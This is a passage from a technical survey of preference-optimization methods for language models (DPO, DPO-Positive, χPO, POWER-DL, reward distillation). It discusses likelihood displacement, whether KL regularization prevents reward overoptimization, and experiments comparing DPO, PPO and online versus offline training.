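*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) focuses on pairs of almost identical responses, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in one digit. Suppose both solutions continue with the same word, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9 after the correct digit and 0.6 after the wrong one. The gradient on a token's score is 1 minus its probability, so DPO pushes the word's score up by 0.1 in the preferred solution and down by 0.4 in the rejected one. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, the pushes combine, and the word becomes less likely in both.

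Their remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the log-ratio gap before applying the DPO loss:

λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_w|x)).

The penalty is zero unless the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference. Once that happens, making the rejected response less likely lowers the loss only if it doesn't reduce the preferred response's probability too much.

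*Rethinking DPO* (2025) compares DPO and DPO-Positive on a toy problem. DPO drove the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses to zero. DPO-Positive kept the preferred response's probability from falling but did not raise it, and the rejected response's probability still went to zero. The probability lost by the rejected response must therefore have gone to responses outside the pair, which DPO-Positive's penalty does not restrain.

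Razin and colleagues also sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, an ordinary preference dataset, by edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other. Edit distance did not predict which preferred responses would become less likely during training. Pal and colleagues' explanation seems to apply to closely matched pairs, while CHES also identifies at-risk pairs whose responses use different words.

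### When a fall accompanies improvement

In their work on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues argue that preferred responses have to lose some probability if the policy is to improve. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before running DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference. The average log-ratio over samples from the reference is

E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −KL(π_ref‖π).

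This is minus the forward KL, so any movement away from the reference lowers the average, whether the policy gets better or worse.

Song and colleagues question the premise because they consider it more realistic that the reference produced both the preferred and the rejected responses, in which case the preferred ones are better than its average output. Even then, the probability of preferred responses can fall under the best possible training. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0 and 3 for A, B and C, suppose the reference writes both responses in every pair and labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model. At the exact RLHF optimum, the average log-probability has fallen by about 0.05 for preferred responses and 0.32 for rejected ones. The lost probability has moved to C, which has the highest reward but seldom appears in the data.

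Rafailov and colleagues also estimated the forward KL from held-out preferred responses and compared it with win rates judged by GPT-4. Win rates rose at first as the preferred responses became less likely, then fell as their probability dropped further. In the CHES experiment, the preferred responses in low-scoring pairs became more likely, so *MaPPO* (2025) goes too far when it concludes from the forward-KL argument that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of preferred responses.

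Song and colleagues' Proposition 6.1, on shared parameters, gives a case in which both responses in the data become less likely because the model correctly scores a third response higher. The reference produces the three responses with equal probability. The model represents them with the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and both the reward and the model's scores are linear in these features. The data compare only the first two responses.

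The proof uses reward weights of 10 and 1, which give rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1. This can't be intended, because it makes the unseen third response the worst. Swapping the weights gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the construction then works. The comparisons now imply that the third response is better than the preferred one. With β = 1, the probability of the preferred response falls from 33% to about 1%, that of the rejected response falls to 0.01%, and that of the third response rises to 99%.

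The corrected example is an exception to the claim in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO can't promote a response missing from its data.

Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each. They trained on 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses and left the best response out of the data. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model, the preferred responses became less likely on average, while the best response became more likely.

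The simulation favours correct generalization because the true reward is exactly linear in the features that the policy uses, which isn't guaranteed for a language model. In the No and Never experiment, the model also extended a preference to answers outside the pair, but some of those answers had the opposite meaning. The preferred response's probability can fall whether the model generalizes correctly or incorrectly, so developers have to look at which responses gained probability.

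### Adding a supervised loss

A common remedy is to keep training the model to imitate the preferred responses while running DPO. The combined loss is

DPO loss − α · log π(y_w|x),

where α sets the strength of the supervised term. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), DPO alone lowers the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to βw, where w is the pair's weight. The supervised term raises it in proportion to α. At the start of training with β = 0.1, βw is 0.05, so any α above 0.05 makes the preferred response more likely. The supervised term also keeps working after DPO's weight has faded.

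*Rethinking DPO* reports that adding the supervised term stopped the preferred response's probability from collapsing in its toy comparison. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but Razin and colleagues found that filtering the data raised those rates further. The term corrects how the preferred response's probability moves, but it doesn't make an uninformative preference pair more informative.

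The supervised term also does not limit reverse KL well. Suppose a policy halves the probability of every response it used to give and puts the other half on a single response with a log-probability of −100 under the reference. The supervised term rises by only α · 0.69, because each preferred response is half as likely as before, while the reverse KL rises to about 49 nats. The supervised term works much like a forward KL penalty, which rises little when the policy starts giving a new response. The term does not ensure robustness either, as the next section explains.

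### Stability and signs of drift

DPO's main practical advantage is that it is easier to run than PPO. Each PPO update estimates its gradient from a limited sample of responses, so the estimate is noisy. To reduce the noise, PPO trains a value network to predict how much reward a partly written response will earn, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. Errors in the value network distort the updates. The developer also has to choose learning rates for the policy and value networks, the scale of the rewards, the KL coefficient and a limit on the size of each update, and after changing one, may have to retune the others.

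DPO has fewer settings, mainly β, the learning rate and the length of training. Its loss usually falls smoothly, but the policy's answers can get worse while the loss improves.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training statistics correlated with quality in Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, had little or no correlation with win rates for DPO and SLiC. The correlation was weak for IPO, and it disappeared among models of the same size because it arose only from larger models doing better on both measures. The loss predicted quality no better, and quality sometimes peaked before the end of the first pass through the data.

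The average log-ratio gap can mislead for the same reason as the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* points out that a method can produce a large gap by strongly suppressing rejected responses, even if preferred and unrelated responses also lose probability. A method that suppresses rejected responses less may have a smaller gap but preserve more of the model's earlier abilities.

Tracking each response's log-probability separately reveals changes that the loss and ranking miss, and it takes little extra computation because DPO already computes these values. In the opening example, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313 and the ranking is correct under both policies, but the log-probability of No rises by 0.09 under one and falls by 1.29 under the other. On held-out data, a large fall suggests that the policy is moving away from responses it used to give, but it doesn't show which responses have replaced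 them.

To find those responses, the developer has to generate new ones. The developer can also use a checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts to estimate its reverse KL, without labels or a reward model. In the opening example, the estimate would be about 0.03 nats for one policy and 1.72 for the other, and three-quarters of the second policy's samples would be Yes.

Sampled KL measures distance from the reference, not quality, so it would also be high for a model that had only switched from "Yes" to "yes". Having people or a separate model judge the same samples can show whether the change matters. Generating and judging responses at several checkpoints takes extra compute, but much less than sampling at every training step, as PPO does. Unlike PPO's penalty, these measurements don't push the policy back toward the reference, and the developer can only use them to decide when to stop training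 or which checkpoint to keep.

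## Whether limiting KL divergence is enough

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that limiting a policy's KL divergence from its reference wouldn't prevent overoptimization, even if a developer could hold it at any chosen value with RLHF or by adding a sampled penalty to DPO. They consider KL too weak a penalty for both methods, because a policy with a small KL divergence can give some responses thousands of times as often as the reference does.

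### What a small average can hide

A reference model might give a certain kind of response once in a million times. If the trained policy gives it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference, the probability of that kind of response has risen 10,000-fold, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. The divergence is small because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's responses. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, and it applies to only 1% of those responses.

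Reward estimates are least reliable for responses this rare. A dataset of 100,000 pairs sampled from the reference has about an 18% chance of containing even one. Suppose the reward model overrates this kind of response by 100 and scores everything else correctly. Its root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is 0.1, but it overrates the trained policy's responses by 1 on average.

The average of the ratio itself does limit this error. Write

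C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], averaged over the policy's own responses.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average reward error under π is at most √C(π) times the root-mean-square error under the reference. In the example, C(π) is about 101, so the limit is 1.0, and the average error reaches it. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence, (C(π) − 1)/2, is about 50, while the KL divergence is 0.08.

Learning theorists call C(π) a concentrability coefficient. Under an all-policy guarantee, the amount of data required depends on the largest coefficient of any policy that training could produce, including terrible ones. Under a single-policy guarantee, it depends only on the coefficient of the policy that the developer hopes to match. That coefficient is small if the reference already gives good answers fairly often, even if the data leave out many rare responses. Algorithms usually achieve single-policy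 guarantees through pessimism about poorly covered responses.

### From log z to z + log z

Huang and colleagues build this pessimism into DPO by changing the penalty. Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and consider any penalty that averages a convex function f(z) over the reference's responses. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero shows that, for every response the optimal policy gives,

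r(x, y) = β · f′(z) + a constant for the prompt.

KL divergence corresponds to f(z) = z log z, whose derivative is log z + 1. The constant cancels when comparing two responses, which leaves DPO's implicit reward, β log z. The χ² divergence corresponds to f(z) = (z − 1)²/2, with derivative z − 1. Used alone, it can make the optimal policy give poor responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula fails for those responses. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two penalties together. The derivative of the sum is z + log z, and the loss for their method, χPO, is

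−log σ(β · [(z_w + log z_w) − (z_l + log z_l)]),

where z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. They also clip the quantity inside σ to a fixed range.

The logarithm dominates for ratios well below 1, where χPO behaves much like DPO, but the linear term dominates for large ratios. Raising a ratio from 100 to 101 adds about 0.01β to DPO's implicit reward and 1.01β to χPO's, so χPO can represent the same reward difference with a much smaller change in probability.

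If the rewards span a range R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β, up to a constant. With R/β = 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. If a reward model mistakenly gives the top score to a one-in-a-million response and zero to everything else, the KL-penalized policy produces that response about 2% of the time at R/β = 10. At R/β = 20, it produces the response 99.8% of the time, while the policy under the mixed penalty still produces it only about once in 55,000 responses.

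### The guarantee and its conditions

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's policy falls short of any comparison policy π* in true reward by at most a constant times

V · exp(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/p) / n).

Here n is the number of preference pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, p is the accepted probability of failure, and V limits the differences between implicit rewards. The bound contains only the coefficient of π*, so it is a single-policy guarantee. It implies that some overoptimization results from how algorithms use preference data rather than from missing information. The bound is far too loose to predict the results of real training runs, since exp(2R) alone is about 22,000 when R = 5. Earlier guarantees for the Bradley-Terry model have a similar exponential factor.

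The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference generated the responses, and that the language model can represent the optimal policy under the mixed penalty (realizability). The Bradley-Terry assumption is essential because Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be cyclic.

The best β depends on C(π*), which the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. Setting β proportional to 1/√n doesn't require knowing C(π*), but the bound then grows with C(π*) instead of its square root.

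The limit V matters because the χPO loss, like DPO's, depends only on responses in the dataset. In the earlier example where labelers compare only A with B, a policy that gives C 99% of the time can reach the lowest χPO loss. With β = 1, that policy's implicit rewards differ by up to 109, compared with 9.8 under DPO's formula. A limit of 20 would therefore exclude the policy under χPO but allow it under DPO. Huang and colleagues argue that the limit is reasonable because the optimal policy always satisfies it. But clipping the loss enforces the limit only on pairs in the dataset, and they acknowledge that checking every pair of responses may be impractical.

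### A case where no β works well

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses to one prompt. In a version with 100 preference pairs, the true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The reference model rarely produces B or C, and about 13% of the time neither appears in the data. The learner is given that one of them has reward 1 and the other 0, but these data can't determine which. The table shows what happens if the learner wrongly assigns the reward of 1 to C.

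| Policy | A | B | C | D | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.00003 | 0.60 | 0.003 | 2.75 | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Mixed penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.0004 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The data contain no evidence about B or C, so the learner can at best hope to match a policy that always gives A, which has a reward of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty leads to a policy that mostly gives C and is worse than the reference. The best β for the KL penalty is about 0.22, which raises the true reward to 0.42. The mixed penalty reaches 0.47 at almost the same KL divergence, because it restrains C far more than A.

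Adding a supervised loss doesn't solve the problem. Several groups proposed DPO with such a loss as a form of pessimism and proved single-policy guarantees for it. Those proofs require the set of possible reward functions to be convex, so that it contains the average of any two members. The functions that neural networks of a fixed size can represent don't generally form a convex set.

In the example, only two reward functions are possible, and they differ only in which of B and C is better. A has the same probability under both resulting policies, and so does D. The supervised loss on the responses in the data is therefore the same for both policies, so it can't help the learner avoid the wrong one. If the set of possible reward functions also included the average of the two, which gives both B and C a reward of 0.5, the supervised loss would favour it. At β = 0.1, the policy would then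 produce C only 1% of the time and receive a reward of almost 0.5.

Huang and colleagues use a similar construction with two prompts to prove that no β or weight on the supervised loss gives a single-policy guarantee. With a probability of at least 6%, the trained policy performs worse than a policy that the reference covers well. With n preference pairs, the gap is at least a fixed amount when β is small, and at least a constant divided by log n when β is larger. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 only halves 1/log n, but reduces χPO's bound, which is proportional to 1/√n, tenfold.

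This is a worst-case result in which the learner chooses between only two policies and breaks ties badly. A supervised loss may still help in ordinary training, as it did in the refusal experiment.

### χPO on the summarization task

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with reference summaries from the dataset. The table gives average win rates over three training runs, with standard errors.

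| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally well at their best settings, but χPO tolerates long training and a badly chosen β, while DPO collapses. χPO also had a much lower KL divergence at the same β, as expected, because it adds a second penalty of the same strength. The same β therefore constrains χPO more than DPO.

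The comparison also favours χPO because it had extra settings to tune and DPO did not. To make training stable, Huang and colleagues replaced z + log z with z^α + γ log z and searched over α and γ. The values they list suggest that five of the six χPO results in the table used α = 1/4, which weakens the penalty considerably. With R/β = 10 and γ = 0.1, the version used for all the β = 0.005 runs, the optimal policy can raise a probability about 10,000-fold, not far below KL's 22,000. But this limit grows much more slowly than KL's as β falls. At R/β = 20, it is about 150,000, compared with 485 million under KL. The results are therefore good evidence for penalizing large ratios more heavily than KL does, but weaker evidence for χ² itself.

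### When another model wrote the responses

The χ² penalty measures departure from the reference, so it helps only if the reference's responses resemble those in the preference data. Many developers use existing datasets of responses written by other models. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that when the two differ, even a policy very close to its reference can go wrong.

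The analysis uses three responses, A, B and C, and a policy whose scores can range only from 0 to 1, which keeps it near the reference. Suppose the reference produces the three responses equally often, A has a reward of 1, and B and C have a reward of 0. The data contain many comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C, which C has a 27% chance of winning. If C wins, training raises its score to the maximum.

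The resulting policy gives A and C 42% of the time each, while the best available policy gives A 58% of the time. The unlucky label lowers the reward by about 0.15. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats for the worse policy and 0.12 for the better one, so a tighter KL limit would exclude the better policy first.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this failure can occur with a probability of at least 10% in DPO, IPO and SimPO at any β, and in χPO at any β up to 1/3. They also prove the reverse failure, in which a good response loses its only comparison and training damages a model that was already the best available. Neither result contradicts the χPO guarantee, because the data in these cases don't come from the reference model. Rashidinejad and Tian consider their cases more realistic than the one from Huang and colleagues, in which training changes the scores of responses that aren't in the training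 data.

POWER has no reference model. It compares average log-probabilities per token, much as SimPO does, and adds a supervised loss on the preferred responses. In theory it can match the best policy that the dataset covers, whichever model wrote the responses. POWER still suffers from the reverse failure, so an extended version, POWER-DL, adds dynamic labels. For pairs that are rare in the data, the label gradually moves toward the model's current preference, and the gradient fades before the model has changed much.

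They trained Llama-3-8B models on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, using either the original responses or new ones generated by the starting model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Prompts | Responses written by | Before training | DPO | χPO | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | other models | 8.0% | 18.5% | 11.1% | 31.5% |
| UltraFeedback | other models | 4.8% | 22.5% | 13.2% | 27.0% |
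| HelpSteer2 | starting model | 33.4% | 40.9% | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback | starting model | 33.4% | 44.2% | 44.3% | 49.0% |

χPO did much worse than DPO on other models' responses and about as well on the starting model's own. This fits the theory, but there is a simpler explanation. The starting models in the first two rows were weak, and a strong penalty may have kept the policy too close to them. The win rates come without KL divergences, so they can't distinguish between the two.

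### Putting uncertainty into the reward

A developer can also leave the penalty alone and make the reward estimate more cautious. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring back the reward model but not reinforcement learning. They train the policy so that β times its log-ratio gap matches the difference between the reward model's scores, with the loss

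(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β · log-ratio gap)².

The scores are finite, so every pair has a finite target, even if it has only one label. IPO is the special case in which every pair has the same target. The policy that minimizes this loss is also the RLHF optimum if the training pairs cover every possible response. The pairs need no labels, so a developer can generate as many as the budget allows, but the loss leaves responses outside those pairs as unconstrained as DPO does.

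To allow for errors in the reward model, Fisch and colleagues also train against several plausible reward models and add a penalty on the forward KL. Like a supervised loss, that penalty does little to stop the policy from assigning probability to new responses.

In their main test, they relabelled the TL;DR data with an "oracle" reward model and chose training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They report that distillation, especially the pessimistic kind, clearly beat DPO and IPO on biased data and performed about as well on unbiased data. This shows that a separate reward model can make offline training more robust, but not that the policy stayed closer to its reference.

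In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate the uncertainty from held-out labels. They first train a pilot policy with DPO, then use a separate set of labelled comparisons to calibrate how far to trust its predictions. For each new, unlabelled pair, this calibration gives a set of plausible outcomes. If only one outcome is plausible, the final policy's target preference probability is 1 − ε instead of 1, where ε depends on the developer's chosen error rates. With ε = 0.2, the target for β times the log-ratio gap is 1.39. If either response could plausibly win, the target gap is zero.

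Liu and colleagues prove that this caution can leave a bias that no amount of unlabelled data removes. Their performance guarantee also requires the comparisons to control reward errors for every policy the model can represent, so it lacks χPO's robustness to poor coverage. On Qwen3-8B, the method ranked 66.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO, and its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller on average. Those gains are too small to suggest much practical benefit yet.

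### The same weakness in RLHF

The limit of exp(R/β) comes from the RLHF objective, so it applies to both RLHF and DPO. In the four-response example, the optimal policies for PPO with the same mistaken reward model and a KL penalty would be exactly those in the table. The remedy also applies to RLHF, for which Huang and colleagues prove a similar single-policy guarantee with a smoothed χ² penalty. That guarantee doesn't need the limit V, because developers can clip an explicit reward model's scores directly.

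The claim that only direct methods lose control is therefore too broad. RLHF can measure the reverse KL and reduce it during training, which standard DPO can't do. But controlling KL doesn't guarantee good responses under either method, and an offline method with a suitable penalty can have a guarantee that ordinary RLHF lacks.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argue against relying on KL divergence even in RLHF. They study reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential function as the error grows. They prove that, with such errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while its true reward is no better than the reference's.

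For example, suppose the reference produces responses with a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces such responses with probability 10/t gains at least about 10 in average proxy reward. Its KL divergence is 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000, while its χ² divergence rises from about 50,000 to 50 million. If the reference's probability were instead exp(−t), a light tail, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at both values of t.

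Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence than to settle on one of these policies, so true reward could still improve. But they expect true reward to end up no better than the reference's if the errors are heavy-tailed and the developer caps the KL divergence or adjusts β to reach a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Limiting the reward model's scores would prevent this failure. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 Llama-generated responses with Starling 7B, an open reward model, the distribution of scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

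Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. In Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiments, however, true quality eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, because the features that earn an undeserved high score also make a response worse. They conclude that something besides the KL penalty must explain why RLHF works as well as it does, since the penalty doesn't distinguish those features from useful ones.

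## Measurements of reward against KL divergence

Studies that measured both quality and KL divergence on the same policies appear to contradict each other. In the experiment that introduced DPO, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence. A later comparison found that offline training produces lower quality than training on fresh samples at the same divergence.

### DPO against PPO on film reviews

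Rafailov and colleagues measured the frontier of reward against KL divergence in their 2023 paper introducing DPO. The task was to continue a film review in a positive tone, given its first 2 to 8 tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, on IMDb reviews and used the result as the reference. They used a separate sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could compute it exactly for any response.

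For each of 25,000 review openings, the reference model generated four continuations and the classifier labeled all six possible pairs, giving 150,000 pairs. The labels had no noise, because the continuation with the higher classifier score was always labeled as preferred.

The experiment compared DPO, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, with PPO, at target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. One version of PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. Two others used the classifier as the reward, one with the settings of a public software library and one with normalized rewards and further tuning. The sweep also included two simpler baselines, for a total of 22 runs. The average true reward and the KL divergence were measured on test prompts every 100 training steps.

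DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with the versions of PPO that optimized the true reward. No policy can get more true reward than the exact RLHF optimum at the same divergence, because it would then score higher on the RLHF objective. PPO optimized this objective with the true reward and still got less reward than DPO, so the comparison mainly shows that PPO's optimization fell short. Ziegler and colleagues had found the same on a similar task, where PPO came close to the best frontier only after much longer training.

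The task also requires little departure from the reference. If half of the reference's reviews are positive, a policy that writes only those, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. A divergence of 3 nats is enough to keep only the best 5% of responses, and 12 nats only the best 1 in 160,000. Even PPO's lowest target therefore allowed much more divergence than the task required, and PPO's points at low divergence probably came from runs that were still in progress.

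The data suited DPO unusually well because the reference model had written every response and the six comparisons per prompt covered every pair of the four responses. The noise-free labels broke one condition for equivalence with RLHF, but DPO still did well. The experiment is therefore evidence that DPO performs well in practice on an easy, well-covered task, but it doesn't confirm the theorem. Four settings per method also give only a rough frontier, as in the ε-DPO comparison by Lee and colleagues.

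### How far PPO falls short of the best frontier

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out how to estimate the best possible frontier for a language model. They start from an identity for the RLHF optimum:

reward gain over the reference = β · [KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)].

The optimal policy's gain in average reward over the reference, divided by β, equals the reverse KL plus the forward KL. This follows from the formula for π*, which makes the log-ratio log(π*/π_ref) equal to r/β − log Z. Averaged under π*, the log-ratio is the reverse KL. Averaged under the reference, it is the negative of the forward KL. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z and gives the result. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0 and 3 and β = 1, the optimal policy raises the average reward from 0.53 to 0.96. This gain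 of 0.43 is the sum of a reverse KL of 0.24 and a forward KL of 0.19.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far when they say this disproves the common finding that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. β itself changes along the frontier, and if the rewards of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the identity gives a gain of exactly s · √(2 · KL).

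A developer can estimate the frontier without training anything. They sample responses from the reference, weight each in proportion to exp(r/β), and compute the average reward and the KL divergence of the reweighted sample. Repeating this for many values of β traces the frontier.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this limit with best-of-n sampling, PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on the TL;DR summaries and a safety task. GRPO resembles PPO but compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of training a value network. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. Beating PPO therefore doesn't show that a method is near the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

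A reweighted sample of n responses can't have a KL divergence above log n, which limits the range of the estimate. With 8,000 responses per prompt, the limit is about 9 nats, and many trained policies end up much further than that from their reference.

The choice of on-policy algorithm may matter less than an algorithm's distance from the limit suggests. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with a method that learns the value of each possible next token. As the KL coefficient varied, the two methods had very similar frontiers of reward against KL divergence on TL;DR and on Anthropic's dialogue data, even though the settings had been chosen to suit PPO.

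### Sweeping β on human preferences

Rafailov and colleagues studied overoptimization in 2024 by testing how direct alignment methods perform on human preferences as the policy moves further from its reference. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. Each of the 63 runs made a single pass through the 92,000 pairs. They evaluated the final policy and four intermediate checkpoints from each run on 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset, in random order to offset its bias toward one position.

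For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, so overoptimization evidently occurs even without a reward model. The pattern isn't confined to Pythia or to summaries, since DPO and SLiC gave similar curves for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data.

The decline also began early in runs with loose constraints, which did best after about 25% of the epoch and then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. With 128 pairs per batch, that is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Training had not yet repeated any preference pair, so memorizing repeated pairs can't explain the decline.

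For every method, the final KL divergence was lower when β was larger. At the same β, IPO ended closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC and showed less overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues consider this consistent with the argument by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that DPO's loss doesn't enforce the KL constraint effectively.

Part of the difference may only reflect how each method scales β. The sweep used the (z − 1)² form of IPO, which near the start of training restrains the policy about twice as strongly as DPO does at the same β. SLiC also complicates the argument, because its loss has a stopping point but it behaved much like DPO. IPO reduces a gap that exceeds the target, whereas SLiC only stops widening it, which could be why only IPO did better.

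The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL divergences than the 6.9-billion-parameter models at the same settings, performed poorly, and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The larger models had better trade-offs, and with IPO they showed little or no overoptimization.

### The fitted curve

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

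R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref).

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data, and b is unrelated to the KL coefficient β. GPT-4 win rates replaced the gold reward. The curve starts at zero, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large. The gain therefore falls to zero when the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If quality peaks at 16 nats, for example, the formula predicts no remaining gain at about 118 nats.

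The typical error of this fit was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL, did about equally well, so the data support a curve that rises and falls in d but don't favor the logarithmic form. The constants come from finished runs, so a developer can't use the formula to predict where the peak will be.

### Length explains only part of the decline

One possible cause of the decline is that the policy learns to write longer summaries instead of better ones. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on the 2.8-billion-parameter model by adding a length correction to the training objective. The correction changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence, but win rate still rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and overoptimization may have become worse. At low KL divergences, the corrected model had a lower win rate than ordinary DPO, although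 it did better when the comparison accounted for length.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well the length of a policy's response predicted its log-ratio to the reference. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more in policies that had stayed close to the reference. They suggest that a model relies on the simplest features in the data when it has little capacity or is tightly constrained to stay near the reference. If so, a tight constraint limits how far the policy departs from the reference but can make it depend more on a crude shortcut such as length.

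### The same loss with fixed and fresh responses

The β sweep included no RLHF runs, so it can't show whether direct methods overoptimize more than reinforcement learning does. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested one part of this question in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the same IPO loss with two sources of responses.

Following Gao and colleagues, they used a large model instead of people to label preferences. This "gold" preference model, with 11 billion parameters, relabelled the response pairs in four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat from Chatbot Arena. They trained the offline policy directly on those pairs. For on-policy training, they first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the smaller model picked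 the better one, and the policy was trained on the resulting pair.

The policies and the smaller preference model had 770 million parameters in the main experiments. The gold model also evaluated the finished policies by comparing their answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed policy.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased under both kinds of training. On-policy training generally had a higher win rate at the same divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarization and helpfulness.

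Poor tuning of the offline version is an unlikely explanation. Tang and colleagues pooled its results over three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, while the on-policy version used one fixed configuration. However, that configuration drew on earlier work that had tuned the settings extensively for summarization.

Both versions learned from the same gold labels, so the on-policy version had no extra information about the gold model's preferences. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the on-policy version's advantage.

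On-policy training covers a wider range of responses than offline training. To test whether this matters by itself, the researchers saved every pair from an on-policy run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. This barely helped on most datasets, although it closed much of the gap with on-policy training on Chatbot Arena. When they kept the pairs in their original order, offline training reproduced the on-policy run almost exactly, and a small amount of shuffling did little harm. Evidently, it matters that each response comes from a policy close to the current one.

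The smaller preference model also labeled the shuffled pairs, so access to its judgments can't explain the whole gap either. But the test doesn't refute the coverage theorems of Song and colleagues, because even a full record of an on-policy run contains a tiny share of possible responses, and a new offline run can drift toward responses outside that record.

To test whether offline training suffers because its responses are mediocre, Tang and colleagues had the final policy from on-policy training write both responses in every pair. The offline policy trained on these better responses improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs that included at least one response from the reference worked better.

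On-policy policies wrote better responses than offline policies, although they ranked less than 50% of the dataset's pairs correctly and the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% correctly. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The smaller preference model ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policies did, which might have explained the advantage of on-policy training if policies that ranked better had also written better responses.

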